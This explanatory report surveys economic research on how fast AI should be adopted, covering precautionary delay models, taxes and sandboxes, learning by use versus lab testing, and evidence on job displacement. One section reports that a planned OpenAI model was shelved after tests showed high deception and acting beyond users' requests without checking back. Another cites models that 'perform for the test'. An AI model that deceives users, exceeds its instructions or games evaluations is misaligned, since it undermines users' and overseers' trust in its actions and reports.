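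Estimates of extreme AI risk vary widely. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, cite a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differ by a factor of about 100. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI development continues at full speed. Gan's catastrophe is a different event, an irreversible loss of human control during an 18-month burst of progress, but the 75 percent figure is also a judgement, not a measurement.

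The example assumes catastrophic damages. If every sector adopted the technology and half got stuck, yearly damages would exceed the economy's entire output and continue forever. The losses of the Great Depression were far smaller. The figure is not absurd, because damages in the model can include harms outside the market, such as the loss of a democracy.

In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman extend the model to damages smaller than a sector's output. If the damage were a quarter of output and the other inputs stayed the same, the sector should wait only about three years. Once the new technology was a third better than the old one, it would be worth using despite the damage, so being unable to switch back would be only a temporary loss. The model therefore supports precaution against ordinary harms too, but only a short delay. Waiting decades is justified only if there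 is at least some chance of damage larger than the sector's entire output.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when potential damages are large, a more promising technology often justifies slower adoption. If the new technology's quality grows by 3.8 percent a year, 5 percent of sectors should have adopted it by year 20, slightly more than if it grows by 2.6 percent. After about year 22, however, adoption should be lower with the faster growth rate. By year 40, only 30 percent of sectors should have adopted the technology, compared with 78 percent at the slower rate.

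Faster growth initially helps by giving the technology a larger lead. But the damage grows with capability, so a stuck sector's losses increase faster. A net loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 at 2.6 percent growth and $500 at 3.8 percent. Faster growth also makes a delay matter less, because most of the technology's benefits then lie far in the future and a few missed years are a small part of the total.

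This result depends on damage increasing in proportion to capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman instead assume fixed damages, faster growth speeds up adoption, as intuition suggests. They argue that many feared harms from AI grow with capability. That is plausible for disinformation, since better language models write more persuasive lies, but less so for harm caused by mistakes, because a more capable medical program should make fewer of them.

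The model also does not work for very fast growth. If the technology grew faster than the discount rate, its future benefits would add up to infinity, so the example excludes growth of 4 percent or more. It therefore does not apply to forecasts that AI will raise growth to 10 percent.

### Why firms adopt too early

A firm makes the same calculation as society but counts only the damage it will bear itself. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming that a firm bears the square root of the total damage, so a sector that would do damage equal to four times its output bears damage equal to only twice its output. In this example, 92 percent of sectors have adopted by year 30, although 29 percent would be best for society. Adoption is complete by about year 31 instead of year 43.

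These assumptions are fairly generous to firms, since firms bear 45 percent of the damage even in the most harmful sector. A firm that bore none would adopt the new technology as soon as it outperformed the old one.

Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Suppose AI could do 5 units of damage on social media, of which the platforms would bear 1, and 1.5 units in freight planning, of which hauliers would bear 1.4. Social media platforms will adopt first because they have less to lose, even though freight should. Acemoglu and Lensman give a similar example, in which disinformation is disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms.

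### Taxes and sandboxes

Acemoglu and Lensman compare three ways to correct this.

**A separate tax for each sector** can produce the best outcome. The tax equals the chance of getting stuck in the coming year multiplied by the present value of the damage that the firm ignores. If a sector would cause damage worth four times its output and bear half of that damage, its tax would start at 71 percent of the output produced with AI. The tax would fall to 30 percent by year 20 and 12 percent by year 40, as a disaster came to seem less likely. To set these taxes, the government would need to estimate the damage in every sector and how much of it firms would bear.

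A uniform tax needs less information but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Any rate that kept AI off social media would also keep it out of freight. A uniform tax can therefore produce the best outcome only if the sectors that would do the most damage also bear the most damage themselves. If sectors that would do more damage always bear less, the best uniform tax makes every sector wait until some date and then lets them all adopt at once.

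A sandbox lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely and bans it in the others until a set date. For example, a regulator could let freight companies use AI now and make social media platforms wait. In financial regulation, the word usually means a supervised space for testing products. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some sandbox always improves on no regulation if firms bear only part of the damage. When firms would adopt in the reverse of the right order, the best sandbox does at least as well as any uniform tax. In general, combining a sandbox with a tax does better than using either alone.

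The sandbox is the closest formal counterpart to Acemoglu's precautionary regulatory principle, which would slow AI in particular areas. The sandbox also seems the most practical of the three, because a regulator may be able to rank sectors by potential damage without putting a price on it. But the proof shows only that some beneficial sandbox exists, so a badly chosen threshold or date could do more harm than good.

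### What risk aversion changes

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is risk neutral, so losing half its income is as bad as gaining the same amount is good. Jones (2023) shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much such assumptions matter when the harm is human extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction.

Society should then keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because growth is ten times the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times. How much richer people must become to reach ten depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion:

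| Coefficient | Years of AI use | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 percent, society should not use AI at all in any of these cases. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to illustrate the trade-off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that such results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion.

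A risk-aversion coefficient of zero means risk neutrality. A higher value would probably lengthen the waits in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because a disaster would leave people poorer and each lost dollar would matter more to them. Their case for caution is stronger because it does not depend on risk aversion.

However, Jones finds an exception in a second model, where AI carries a one-time extinction risk. With a coefficient of 2, the largest risk worth taking is about 5 percent if AI only raises growth, but 29 percent if it also halves the death rate, because longer lives do not lose value the way extra income does. These percentages do not apply to a depression or a failed democracy, which people can survive. But the comparison suggests that waiting is much harder to justify for AI that saves lives than for AI that makes goods cheaper.

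### Learning without using the technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, nobody uses the new technology for about 18 years, yet the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent in that time. The evidence would have to come from laboratories or other countries. Mainly for simplicity, they assume that society can learn about the risk without using the technology, but they also argue that it can recognise many misuses without wide adoption. This is reasonable for cyberattacks, which researchers can try out on test systems, but much less so for the effect of AI tutors on a generation of pupils. If people discover such harms only through use, as Gans assumes, they would learn little by waiting.

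A period without accidents can also cause overconfidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) describe a firm that learns privately about a technology's dangers. As long as nothing goes wrong, the firm stays just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same information would stop. Under a simple tax, the firm might continue until the harm was very large. They find that a fixed limit on the amount of development protects better against the worst case, and that the regulator should change the limit only in response to its own evidence.

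*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people as learning about a technology both from using it and from the passage of time. In this model, the best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the technology may spread in each period, which the regulator raises faster or slower as evidence arrives. The cap preserves the option value of waiting without requiring people to forgo the technology for 18 years. The result assumes that the regulator can measure how far a technology has spread and enforce the cap, which would be difficult for software that anyone can download.

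### Sectors that have not yet adopted

More than a billion people already use AI, so no government can now choose to start from no use at all. But adoption in the model means switching a sector's production to the new technology, which many users have not done. For example, a hospital's doctors may draft letters with a chatbot but still make every diagnosis without AI.

The rule for a sector that has not adopted AI does not depend on what other sectors have done, because the model adds up gains and damages across sectors. If the count starts at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four years without a disaster would have lowered the probability of one only from 20 to 17 percent. The table keeps the other inputs unchanged and shows how much better AI would now have to be than the existing way of working before a sector should adopt it.

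| Damage after a disaster | Lead needed if the chance of getting stuck is 50% | Lead needed if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to output | 21% | 4% |
| Twice output | 74% | 11% |
| Three times output | About 210% | 19% |
| Five times output | No lead is enough yet | 38% |

Low-damage sectors should therefore adopt AI as soon as it is clearly better, and high-damage sectors should delay adopting even very good AI. The last column suggests that, instead of delaying, a sector could follow Collingridge's advice and keep AI easy to abandon. A court system that kept enough clerks able to work without AI could reasonably adopt it much earlier than one that did not.

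Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models how AI adoption can become hard to reverse. People copy their more successful colleagues, and their own skills decline while they rely on AI. With the model's standard settings, experts adopt AI only if it does better than they do. But once everyone depends on it, they return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about a third of the expert level. If people relearn skills twice as fast, that threshold rises to about half. The model is theoretical, but it suggests that retraining could reduce the chance of people remaining dependent on AI, and that even a temporary period of cheap AI could create lasting dependence.

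Whether adoption can be reversed also matters for sectors that already use AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a sector can switch back freely at any time before a disaster, so under their rule high-damage sectors would withdraw from AI now. In Lambiotte's model, withdrawing becomes harder the longer people have relied on AI. Where a sector cannot go back, regulators would do better to concentrate on uses that are not yet established.

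Finally, Acemoglu and Lensman treat the old technology as perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that halting progress is not safe once a risky technology exists, because further progress may produce ways to reduce the danger. A bank that refuses to use AI still faces criminals who use AI to find weaknesses in the bank's systems. If AI also provides the best defence, waiting to adopt it could increase the bank's risk.

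## Does society learn more about AI's harms by waiting or by using it?

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay assumes that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, even if nobody uses it. If people can discover a harm only by using AI widely, a country that waits learns nothing about it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that a government may then do better to speed up adoption. The version published in *Economic Policy* (Gans, 2025) reaches the same conclusion.

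### When use is the only way to learn

Gans's model has two periods, which can be read as years. Suppose a country must decide how many of its schools will use an AI tutor. If all of them use it, the benefit is $1 billion a year. There is a 25 percent chance that the tutor is harmful, in which case full use also does $4 billion of damage a year. Using it in only half the schools halves both the benefit and the damage. The country values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

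On this information alone, the tutor's expected value is zero (1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0), so any reason to hurry or to wait must come from learning.

Gans assumes that if the tutor is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first year equals the share of schools that use it. Suppose first that schools can drop the tutor at no cost. If all of them use it, the country knows after a year whether it is harmful. There is a 75 percent chance that the tutor is harmless and the country continues with it; otherwise the country stops. The plan is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × $1 billion, or $675 million. If no school uses the tutor, the country knows no more in the second year than it did before, and its plan is worth nothing. It should therefore adopt the tutor in every school immediately.

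In general, with benefit b, damage d, chance of harm μ, discount factor δ and a first-year share of schools x, the value is:

x(b − μd) + δ[(b − μd) + μx(d − b)]

The first term is the expected result of the first year. The square brackets contain the second year's result if the country used the tutor everywhere regardless of what it found, plus the loss it avoids by stopping when it finds harm.

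Now suppose that a school that adopts the tutor can never give it up. Full adoption would still reveal the truth, but too late for anyone to act on it. The best choice is to start with half the schools, which leads to one of two results in the second year:

- **Harm comes to light (12.5 percent chance).** Half the schools are stuck with a harmful tutor and lose $1.5 billion. The other half never adopt it.
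- **No harm comes to light (87.5 percent chance).** The probability that the tutor is harmful falls from 25 to 14 percent, so the remaining schools adopt it. The expected gain is about $430 million.

Together these are worth about $169 million today. The general formula becomes:

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The product x(1 − x) reflects the fact that the country learns more when x is larger, but fewer schools are left to benefit from what it learns. The best share is 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)], or all schools if this exceeds 1, provided that the whole plan is worth more than never adopting.

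### When researchers can learn without use

Suppose instead that researchers have a 50 percent chance of detecting a harmful tutor within a year, even if no school uses it. If schools cannot stop using the tutor once they adopt it, the country should wait, because early adopters would add nothing to what the researchers find and might be left with a harmful tutor. The table gives the best first-year choice in each case and its value.

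| | Schools can go back | Schools cannot go back |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt fully ($675 million) | Adopt half ($169 million) |
| Lab learning | Makes no difference ($338 million) | Wait ($338 million) |

The chance of harm in this example is exactly between optimistic and pessimistic, and the advice changes if the chance is higher or lower. The next table shows what share of schools should use the tutor in the first year for other chances of harm.

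| Chance of harm | No learning possible | By doing, can go back | By doing, cannot go back | In the lab, can go back | In the lab, cannot go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% | All | None |
| 25% | No difference | All | 50% | No difference | None |
| 27% | None | All | 45% | None | None |
| 35% | None | All | None | None | None |

Learning about harms in the lab never gives a government a reason to adopt an AI tutor sooner, but learning through use always does if schools can later stop using it. If they cannot, learning through use makes an optimistic government more cautious and a pessimistic one bolder, because the pessimistic government would otherwise never try the tutor.

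A country that can go back should try the tutor as long as the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), which is 39 percent here. If it cannot go back, the limit is about 29 percent. (The 2024 draft implies limits of 61 and 33 percent, because it has a sign error in the first formula and does not compare the second plan with never adopting.)

These limits fall quickly as the possible damage rises. If a harmful tutor would do $100 billion of damage a year, the country should try it only when the chance of harm is below about 2 percent, even with the option to stop. The argument for learning by doing is therefore much weaker for a catastrophe than for an ordinary harm. It also assumes that the damage ends when the use ends, which would not be true if the country lost its democracy.

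Gans treats the two kinds of learning separately, but most applications allow some of both. If the two kinds work independently in the example and schools cannot reverse adoption, a lab with a 20 percent chance of detecting harm would reduce the best first-year share from 50 to about 38 percent. A chance of 50 percent or more would reduce it to zero, so a government could justify waiting even with an imperfect lab.

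A government can also prepare to limit the damage, for example by investing in retraining or cybersecurity. If such measures halved the tutor's possible damage to $2 billion, all schools should adopt the tutor at once, even if they could not stop using it later. Learning would also be worth less, because the loss it could help avoid would be smaller.

### Testing on a few users first

Both Gans's view and his opponents' view allow for limited trials. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an article for a general audience, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit them. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out when a regulator should require such trials.

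In the paper's model, a developer releases an AI product either to everyone or to a limited group first, and later decides whether to sell it widely or withdraw it. Some developers would run a trial even if no rule required it, because harm could hurt them too. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. But because a developer ignores most of the harm to other people, it skips some trials that society would want, runs others on too many users, and sells some products despite bad results.

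Liability could correct this if developers judged the risk as society does and could pay for all the damage. Suppose a product is worth $50 million, all of which goes to its developer, and society estimates a 10 percent chance that it will do $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so nobody should release it. But a developer who puts the chance at 2 percent expects to pay only $20 million, and would release it. A developer who accepts the 10 percent figure but has only $200 million also expects to pay $20 million, and would release it too.

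A tax in advance does not solve the problem either. To set it correctly, the regulator would need to know what each developer believes, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct limits work better. The regulator caps the number of users in a trial, looks at the results, and then approves the product or orders its withdrawal. If the initial risk is low enough, the regulator allows full release without a trial.

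This policy produces the best outcome in the model, but only as judged by society's own estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares. The model also assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society. A regulator who exaggerated the danger would block useful products, and that would count as a success in the model.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should allow or forbid a product outright, on present evidence, if nobody can withdraw it after release. This seems too strict, because even if ten schools cannot undo a trial, every other school can still stay out. That is why partial adoption made sense in Gans's example.

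How much a small trial reveals depends on how many users it takes to expose a harm. A few thousand customers may be enough to show that a program misjudges loan applications. The model also allows for cases where only release to the whole population can show for certain whether a technology is harmful, and a small trial may then reveal very little.

### What tests before release can show

Studying a product in the lab works well when it behaves the same way in the market, as drugs and building materials do. Gans thinks lab studies are less reliable when AI interacts with human behaviour. Researchers can observe a program's direct effects on the people in a study, but not what happens once everyone else has adjusted to it.

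In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI found these faults in the lab, before any member of the public used the model, so a short delay was informative.

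The same tests could not have shown how the model would affect wages or elections. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a later model, has three tracked categories of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Even if a company added a test of whether its model can do a paralegal's work, a perfect score would not show whether law firms would dismiss paralegals, cut their prices or take on more cases. Economic Policy's *AI harms and adoption* gives replacing workers as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real use.

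Most harms have one part that researchers can test and another that they cannot:

| Possible harm | What tests can show before release | What appears only with use |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Whether the program rejects more women on past applications | Whether recruiters follow or ignore its scores |
| Cyberattacks | Whether the model can break into test systems | How often criminals use it, and how fast defenders respond |
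| Lower wages | Which tasks the model can do, and at what cost | How many jobs employers cut, and where the workers go |
| Damage to elections | Whether its false stories persuade people in an experiment | Whether enough voters see them to change a result |

Lab tests can be unreliable even for the harms they are able to detect. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test". In Gans's terms, a lab that seems to detect half of all harmful products may detect far fewer, in which case a year without any detected harm is weaker evidence of safety.

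Learning about AI in the lab can also cause harm, although in Gans's model its only drawback is the time it takes. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) report in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that badly designed experiments at AI companies in the summer of 2026 led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so a rule that slowed only rollout would not have prevented these attacks.

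Who does the testing also matters. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company has some reason to withdraw a model that deceives its customers, but much less reason to withdraw one that works well and lowers other people's wages.

### What schools have learned by using AI

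Schools are a useful test of the opposite approach, because pupils used AI widely before anyone knew how it would affect their learning. Acemoglu and Lensman also used language models in secondary schools as their example of adoption that might be irreversible.

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts tried to withdraw generative AI tools from students. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, New York City announced a ban for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

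These decisions show that school authorities can change the rules after years of use, but pupils may keep using chatbots, since most can reach one on a phone at home. New York's ban also leaves out high schools, which are closest to the original example. The city has reversed its policy before. It blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023 and lifted the block about four months later. Official policy on AI in schools seems fairly easy to reverse, but pupils' habits may not be, and a pupil cannot easily make up two years of missed writing practice.

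Years of use will not necessarily show whether AI helps or harms learning. Gans suggests that its effects in schools may change over time. Generative AI may make assessment harder and so demotivate students, but over the longer term it also gives them new and personalised sources of learning.

A school district cannot tell whether AI harms pupils simply by comparing those who use it with those who do not, because the two groups may differ in other ways. If pupils who use chatbots get lower marks, the chatbots may be harming them, or struggling pupils may be more likely to ask for help. Having more pupils use chatbots would not show which explanation is correct.

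This is a serious problem for the argument in favour of learning by doing, because Gans assumes that full use reveals any harm for certain. If full use revealed a harmful tutor only one time in ten in his reversible case, full adoption would be worth about $68 million instead of $675 million. The highest chance of harm at which the country should still try the tutor would fall from 39 to 26 percent. That is barely above the level at which the tutor is worth using with no learning.

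Full adoption can even make AI's harms harder to learn about, because it leaves no non-users for comparison. If a district gave the tutor to a random half of its schools this year and to the rest next year, it could compare the two groups' test results in the meantime. The district might then learn more from half adoption than from full adoption, a possibility that Gans's model rules out by assumption. A random trial would still miss effects on the whole economy, such as any change in the value of a school certificate when every applicant has used AI.

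### Proposals to measure AI's harms

Some researchers think the argument about speed distracts from this problem. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) propose a standardised system for tracking AI's harms, with independent verification. Common definitions would let a regulator compare companies and years, and outside checks would make it harder for companies to leave out harms.

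The OECD runs a monitor that classifies events in news reports as AI incidents or hazards. One August entry, OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), concerns a pause in developing an AI model that might carry out cyberattacks by itself. This kind of monitor is much better suited to sudden events that journalists notice than to slow harms. For example, AI could reduce clerks' pay by 1 percent a year for ten years without ever causing an incident that journalists would report.

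Measuring slow harms requires data on outcomes, such as wages, test scores or trust in elections, and records of who used AI and when. Companies hold many of the usage records, so a regulator would probably need a legal right to see them. It would also need a comparison group, because wages can fall for many reasons other than AI.

Gans describes another proposal, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, that connects measurement to enforcement. Governments set the outcomes they want, such as a low rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies must hire one of these regulators, and the government judges each regulator by its results. This could work for fraud, which banks already count, but it would be harder for political harms because people disagree about what to count.

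Poor measurement could also give false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Assessors may focus on harms that are easy to test for, so a product could pass every check while its effects on work went unexamined.

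Measurement has to start before rollout, because once pupils have used AI, nobody can test how they performed before it. This can justify a short delay even when a harm can only be discovered through use. A school authority that waited one term before introducing an AI tutor, so that it could test its pupils and choose comparison schools at random, would lose a term's benefits but have a much better chance of finding out whether the tutor worked.

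## Could AI displace workers faster than an economy can absorb?

Governments already count jobs every month, so regulators can track employment without a new measuring system. So far the counts show no mass displacement. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The clearest warning sign is that employment has fallen among people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks.

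Past economies absorbed millions of displaced farm workers and typists over decades. The worry is that AI could cause a similar change in only a few years.

### From lost jobs to a catastrophe

Mass layoffs lead to a catastrophe only if several other things go wrong as well. To begin with, people must lose jobs faster than other employers hire them. If s is the share of workers who lose their job each month, and f is the share of unemployed people who find one, unemployment settles at s / (s + f):

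| Workers who lose their job each month | Unemployed people who find work each month | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 4% |
| 3% | 24% | 11% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 3% | 9% | 25% |
| 8% | 24% | 25% |

If job losses tripled while hiring held up, the result would be a severe recession. Unemployment would reach its 1933 level only if hiring also weakened or job losses rose eightfold. AI could weaken hiring by taking over the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. For example, a paralegal who loses work to software can't become an insurance clerk if insurers are buying similar software.

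Workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, but the money their employers save goes to owners as profit, to customers as lower prices, or to the companies that supply AI. Total demand falls only if these groups spend much less of that money than the workers would have, and if the central bank and the government do not make up the difference. At present, AI also adds to demand. Rainey notes that heavy investment in AI helped American manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

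Public finances are vulnerable because many governments depend on taxing wages. An American clerk earning $50,000 a year and the clerk's employer together pay $7,650 (15.3 percent) in payroll tax, which mainly funds pensions and health care for older people. If software costing $15,000 a year replaces the clerk, this revenue disappears, along with the clerk's income tax. But the employer's profit rises by about $38,800, and corporation tax at 21 percent would collect about $8,200 of that. A fiscal crisis therefore requires that legislators leave the tax system as it is and that most of the gains escape tax, for instance because competition turns them into lower prices or because companies book the profits abroad.

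Job losses from AI would lead to catastrophe only if the political reaction made matters worse, which is far from certain. Voters who fear unemployment may get better benefits and more training. According to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects something like this from the Democrats, who won the November midterm elections. The dangerous case is closer to Germany after 1930, where a slump helped the Nazis, who then abolished free elections.

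### Workers who cannot borrow through the transition

Even if displaced workers eventually recover, they may suffer badly in the meantime. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that this hardship can justify slowing automation even for a government that does not care about inequality.

Their model has one occupation that firms can automate and one that they cannot. Automation lowers wages in the first and raises them in the second. Workers in the first want to move to the second, but opportunities come at random. Some movers spend time unemployed or retraining, and all permanently lose part of their productivity because their old skills do not fully carry over. In the meantime, they can borrow only a limited amount.

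Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year but lets the same worker earn $11,000 more next year in a growing occupation. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the worker is $577 better off in today's money and could borrow to get through the year. But a worker with no savings and no access to credit may value a dollar today as much as $1.30 next year. That worker is $1,538 worse off. The firm plans its investments at the market interest rate and ignores the worker's shortage of cash, so it automates too quickly.

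Beraja and Zorzi fitted a larger version of the model to the American economy, including the decline of routine jobs since 1980. Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without intervention, and 22 years under the best policy. The government slows it with a tax on automation investment that starts at about 5 percent, rises to about 7 percent over a decade, and disappears after about 25 years. The table shows the effect on welfare, expressed as an equivalent change in consumption.

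| Group | Effect of slowing automation |
|---|---|
| Workers in the automated occupation | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| Later generations | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

The overall gain is small and seems to depend heavily on modelling choices. In their 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi put it at 4 percent, twenty times the published figure. The transition in the model is also fairly gentle, with the wage gap between the two occupations taking 15 years to reach half its final size. They found larger gains in simulations where the gap opened faster than in the data. This suggests that the case for slowing AI is stronger if it displaces people quickly, but they do not estimate how much stronger.

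A government that could give displaced workers enough money to get through the transition would not need to slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefits of a tax on automation would cost about $19,000 per automated worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the present value of an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, at its 2022 budget. They add that slowing automation need not mean a net tax, because many governments subsidise investment in equipment and could temporarily reduce the subsidy for automation.

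### Layoffs that cost other firms their customers

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, displaced workers run short of money, but firms still have enough customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a shortage of customers.

How serious this is depends on absorption, the share η of lost pay that displaced workers recover through new jobs or benefits. In the earlier example, the wage is 100, AI costs 30, and workers spend half their income on the sector's products, so each layoff removes ℓ = 0.5 × (1 − η) × 100 in sales. Each of the ten firms bears a tenth of this loss and automates (70 − ℓ/10) percent of its jobs, but their total profit would be highest at (70 − ℓ) percent.

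| Share of lost pay recovered | Jobs firms automate | Jobs automated at highest total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 20% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 35% |
| 60% | 68% | 50% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 71% | 80% |

If displaced workers recover all their pay, the problem of excessive automation disappears. If they move into better jobs than they had before, firms automate too little, because part of the benefit goes to competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because displaced workers have suffered large, lasting earnings losses in the past.

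If displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, the ten firms increase their profits by only 1.2 per original job, compared with 6.1 if they had all stopped at automating 35 percent of jobs. Workers' average income, including what they recover, falls from 100 to 53, compared with 76 if the firms had stopped at 35 percent. A tax of 31.5 on each automated job would make every firm stop there. A tax on profits would not change how much firms automate, because the choice that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. A universal basic income would support living standards but leave the incentive to automate unchanged. Retraining would help directly by raising η, the share of lost income that workers recover.

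These figures describe a very large redistribution of income, but not a depression. Firms in the basic model always produce the same amount, so weaker demand lowers only their prices. In the 1930s, by contrast, companies that could not sell their goods cut production and dismissed more workers, who then bought less. The model also has no central bank or government budget, and firms make a single decision about automation, so it cannot show whether the economy would absorb displaced workers fast enough.

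### What payroll records show

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August revision of a study first released a year earlier. The title compares young workers to the birds miners carried to detect gas. The study uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

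The three economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, here meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over. They then compared the groups' employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | about +4% |
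| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

The first two rows show no widespread displacement. The study's best-known figure, a 19 percent gap, comes from the last two rows. Young people's employment in exposed occupations is at 89 on an index where November 2022 is 100. If it had grown by 10 percent, as it did in the comparison group, it would be at 110. Roughly half of the gap therefore reflects growth in the comparison group rather than a loss of jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

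Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have cut young people's jobs mostly by hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more, and base pay has changed little. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it more as an aid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. But it shrinks when they adjust for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The sample also contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*,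 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say that the gap is smaller in national surveys and that estimates which adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

How to measure "exposure" is disputed. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, compared five measures and found that they disagreed most about the jobs people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers (reported in Lichtenberg 2026, *We are driving in the fog*). But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern with several alternative measures, so the gap is less likely to come from one bad classification.

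Other studies mostly agree that total employment has not suffered:

- Bick and colleagues tracked firms' adoption of AI in the United States and Europe and found that it had not reduced employment, according to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*.
- Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment, and a review by the International Labour Organization concluded that large-scale displacement remains limited. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes both, which appeared in June.
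- A study by the AI company Anthropic found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed and unexposed workers, and an International Monetary Fund analysis of Denmark found no jump in unemployment either. Both results come from a business guide by Digital Applied (2026), which also mentions a 14 percent fall in the rate at which young people find jobs in exposed occupations. That last result was only marginally significant.

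These findings are compatible with the gap among young workers, because people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce and their losses barely affect national totals. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that researchers have also found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in other American data and in Britain. AI has probably contributed to the gap, but the evidence does not show by how much.

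Displaced workers need someone to hire them, so an economy absorbs them more slowly when companies cut back on hiring. A company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave causes no wave of layoffs, but it harms the people it would otherwise have hired.

### Call centres

Call centres are a useful test because answering customers' questions is among the tasks chatbots do best. Global call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the first such declines since at least 2009.

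Revelio Labs also compared employment in call centres with other white-collar employment. In middle-income countries, the two grew together before ChatGPT's release. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the comparison does not rule out other changes specific to call centres.

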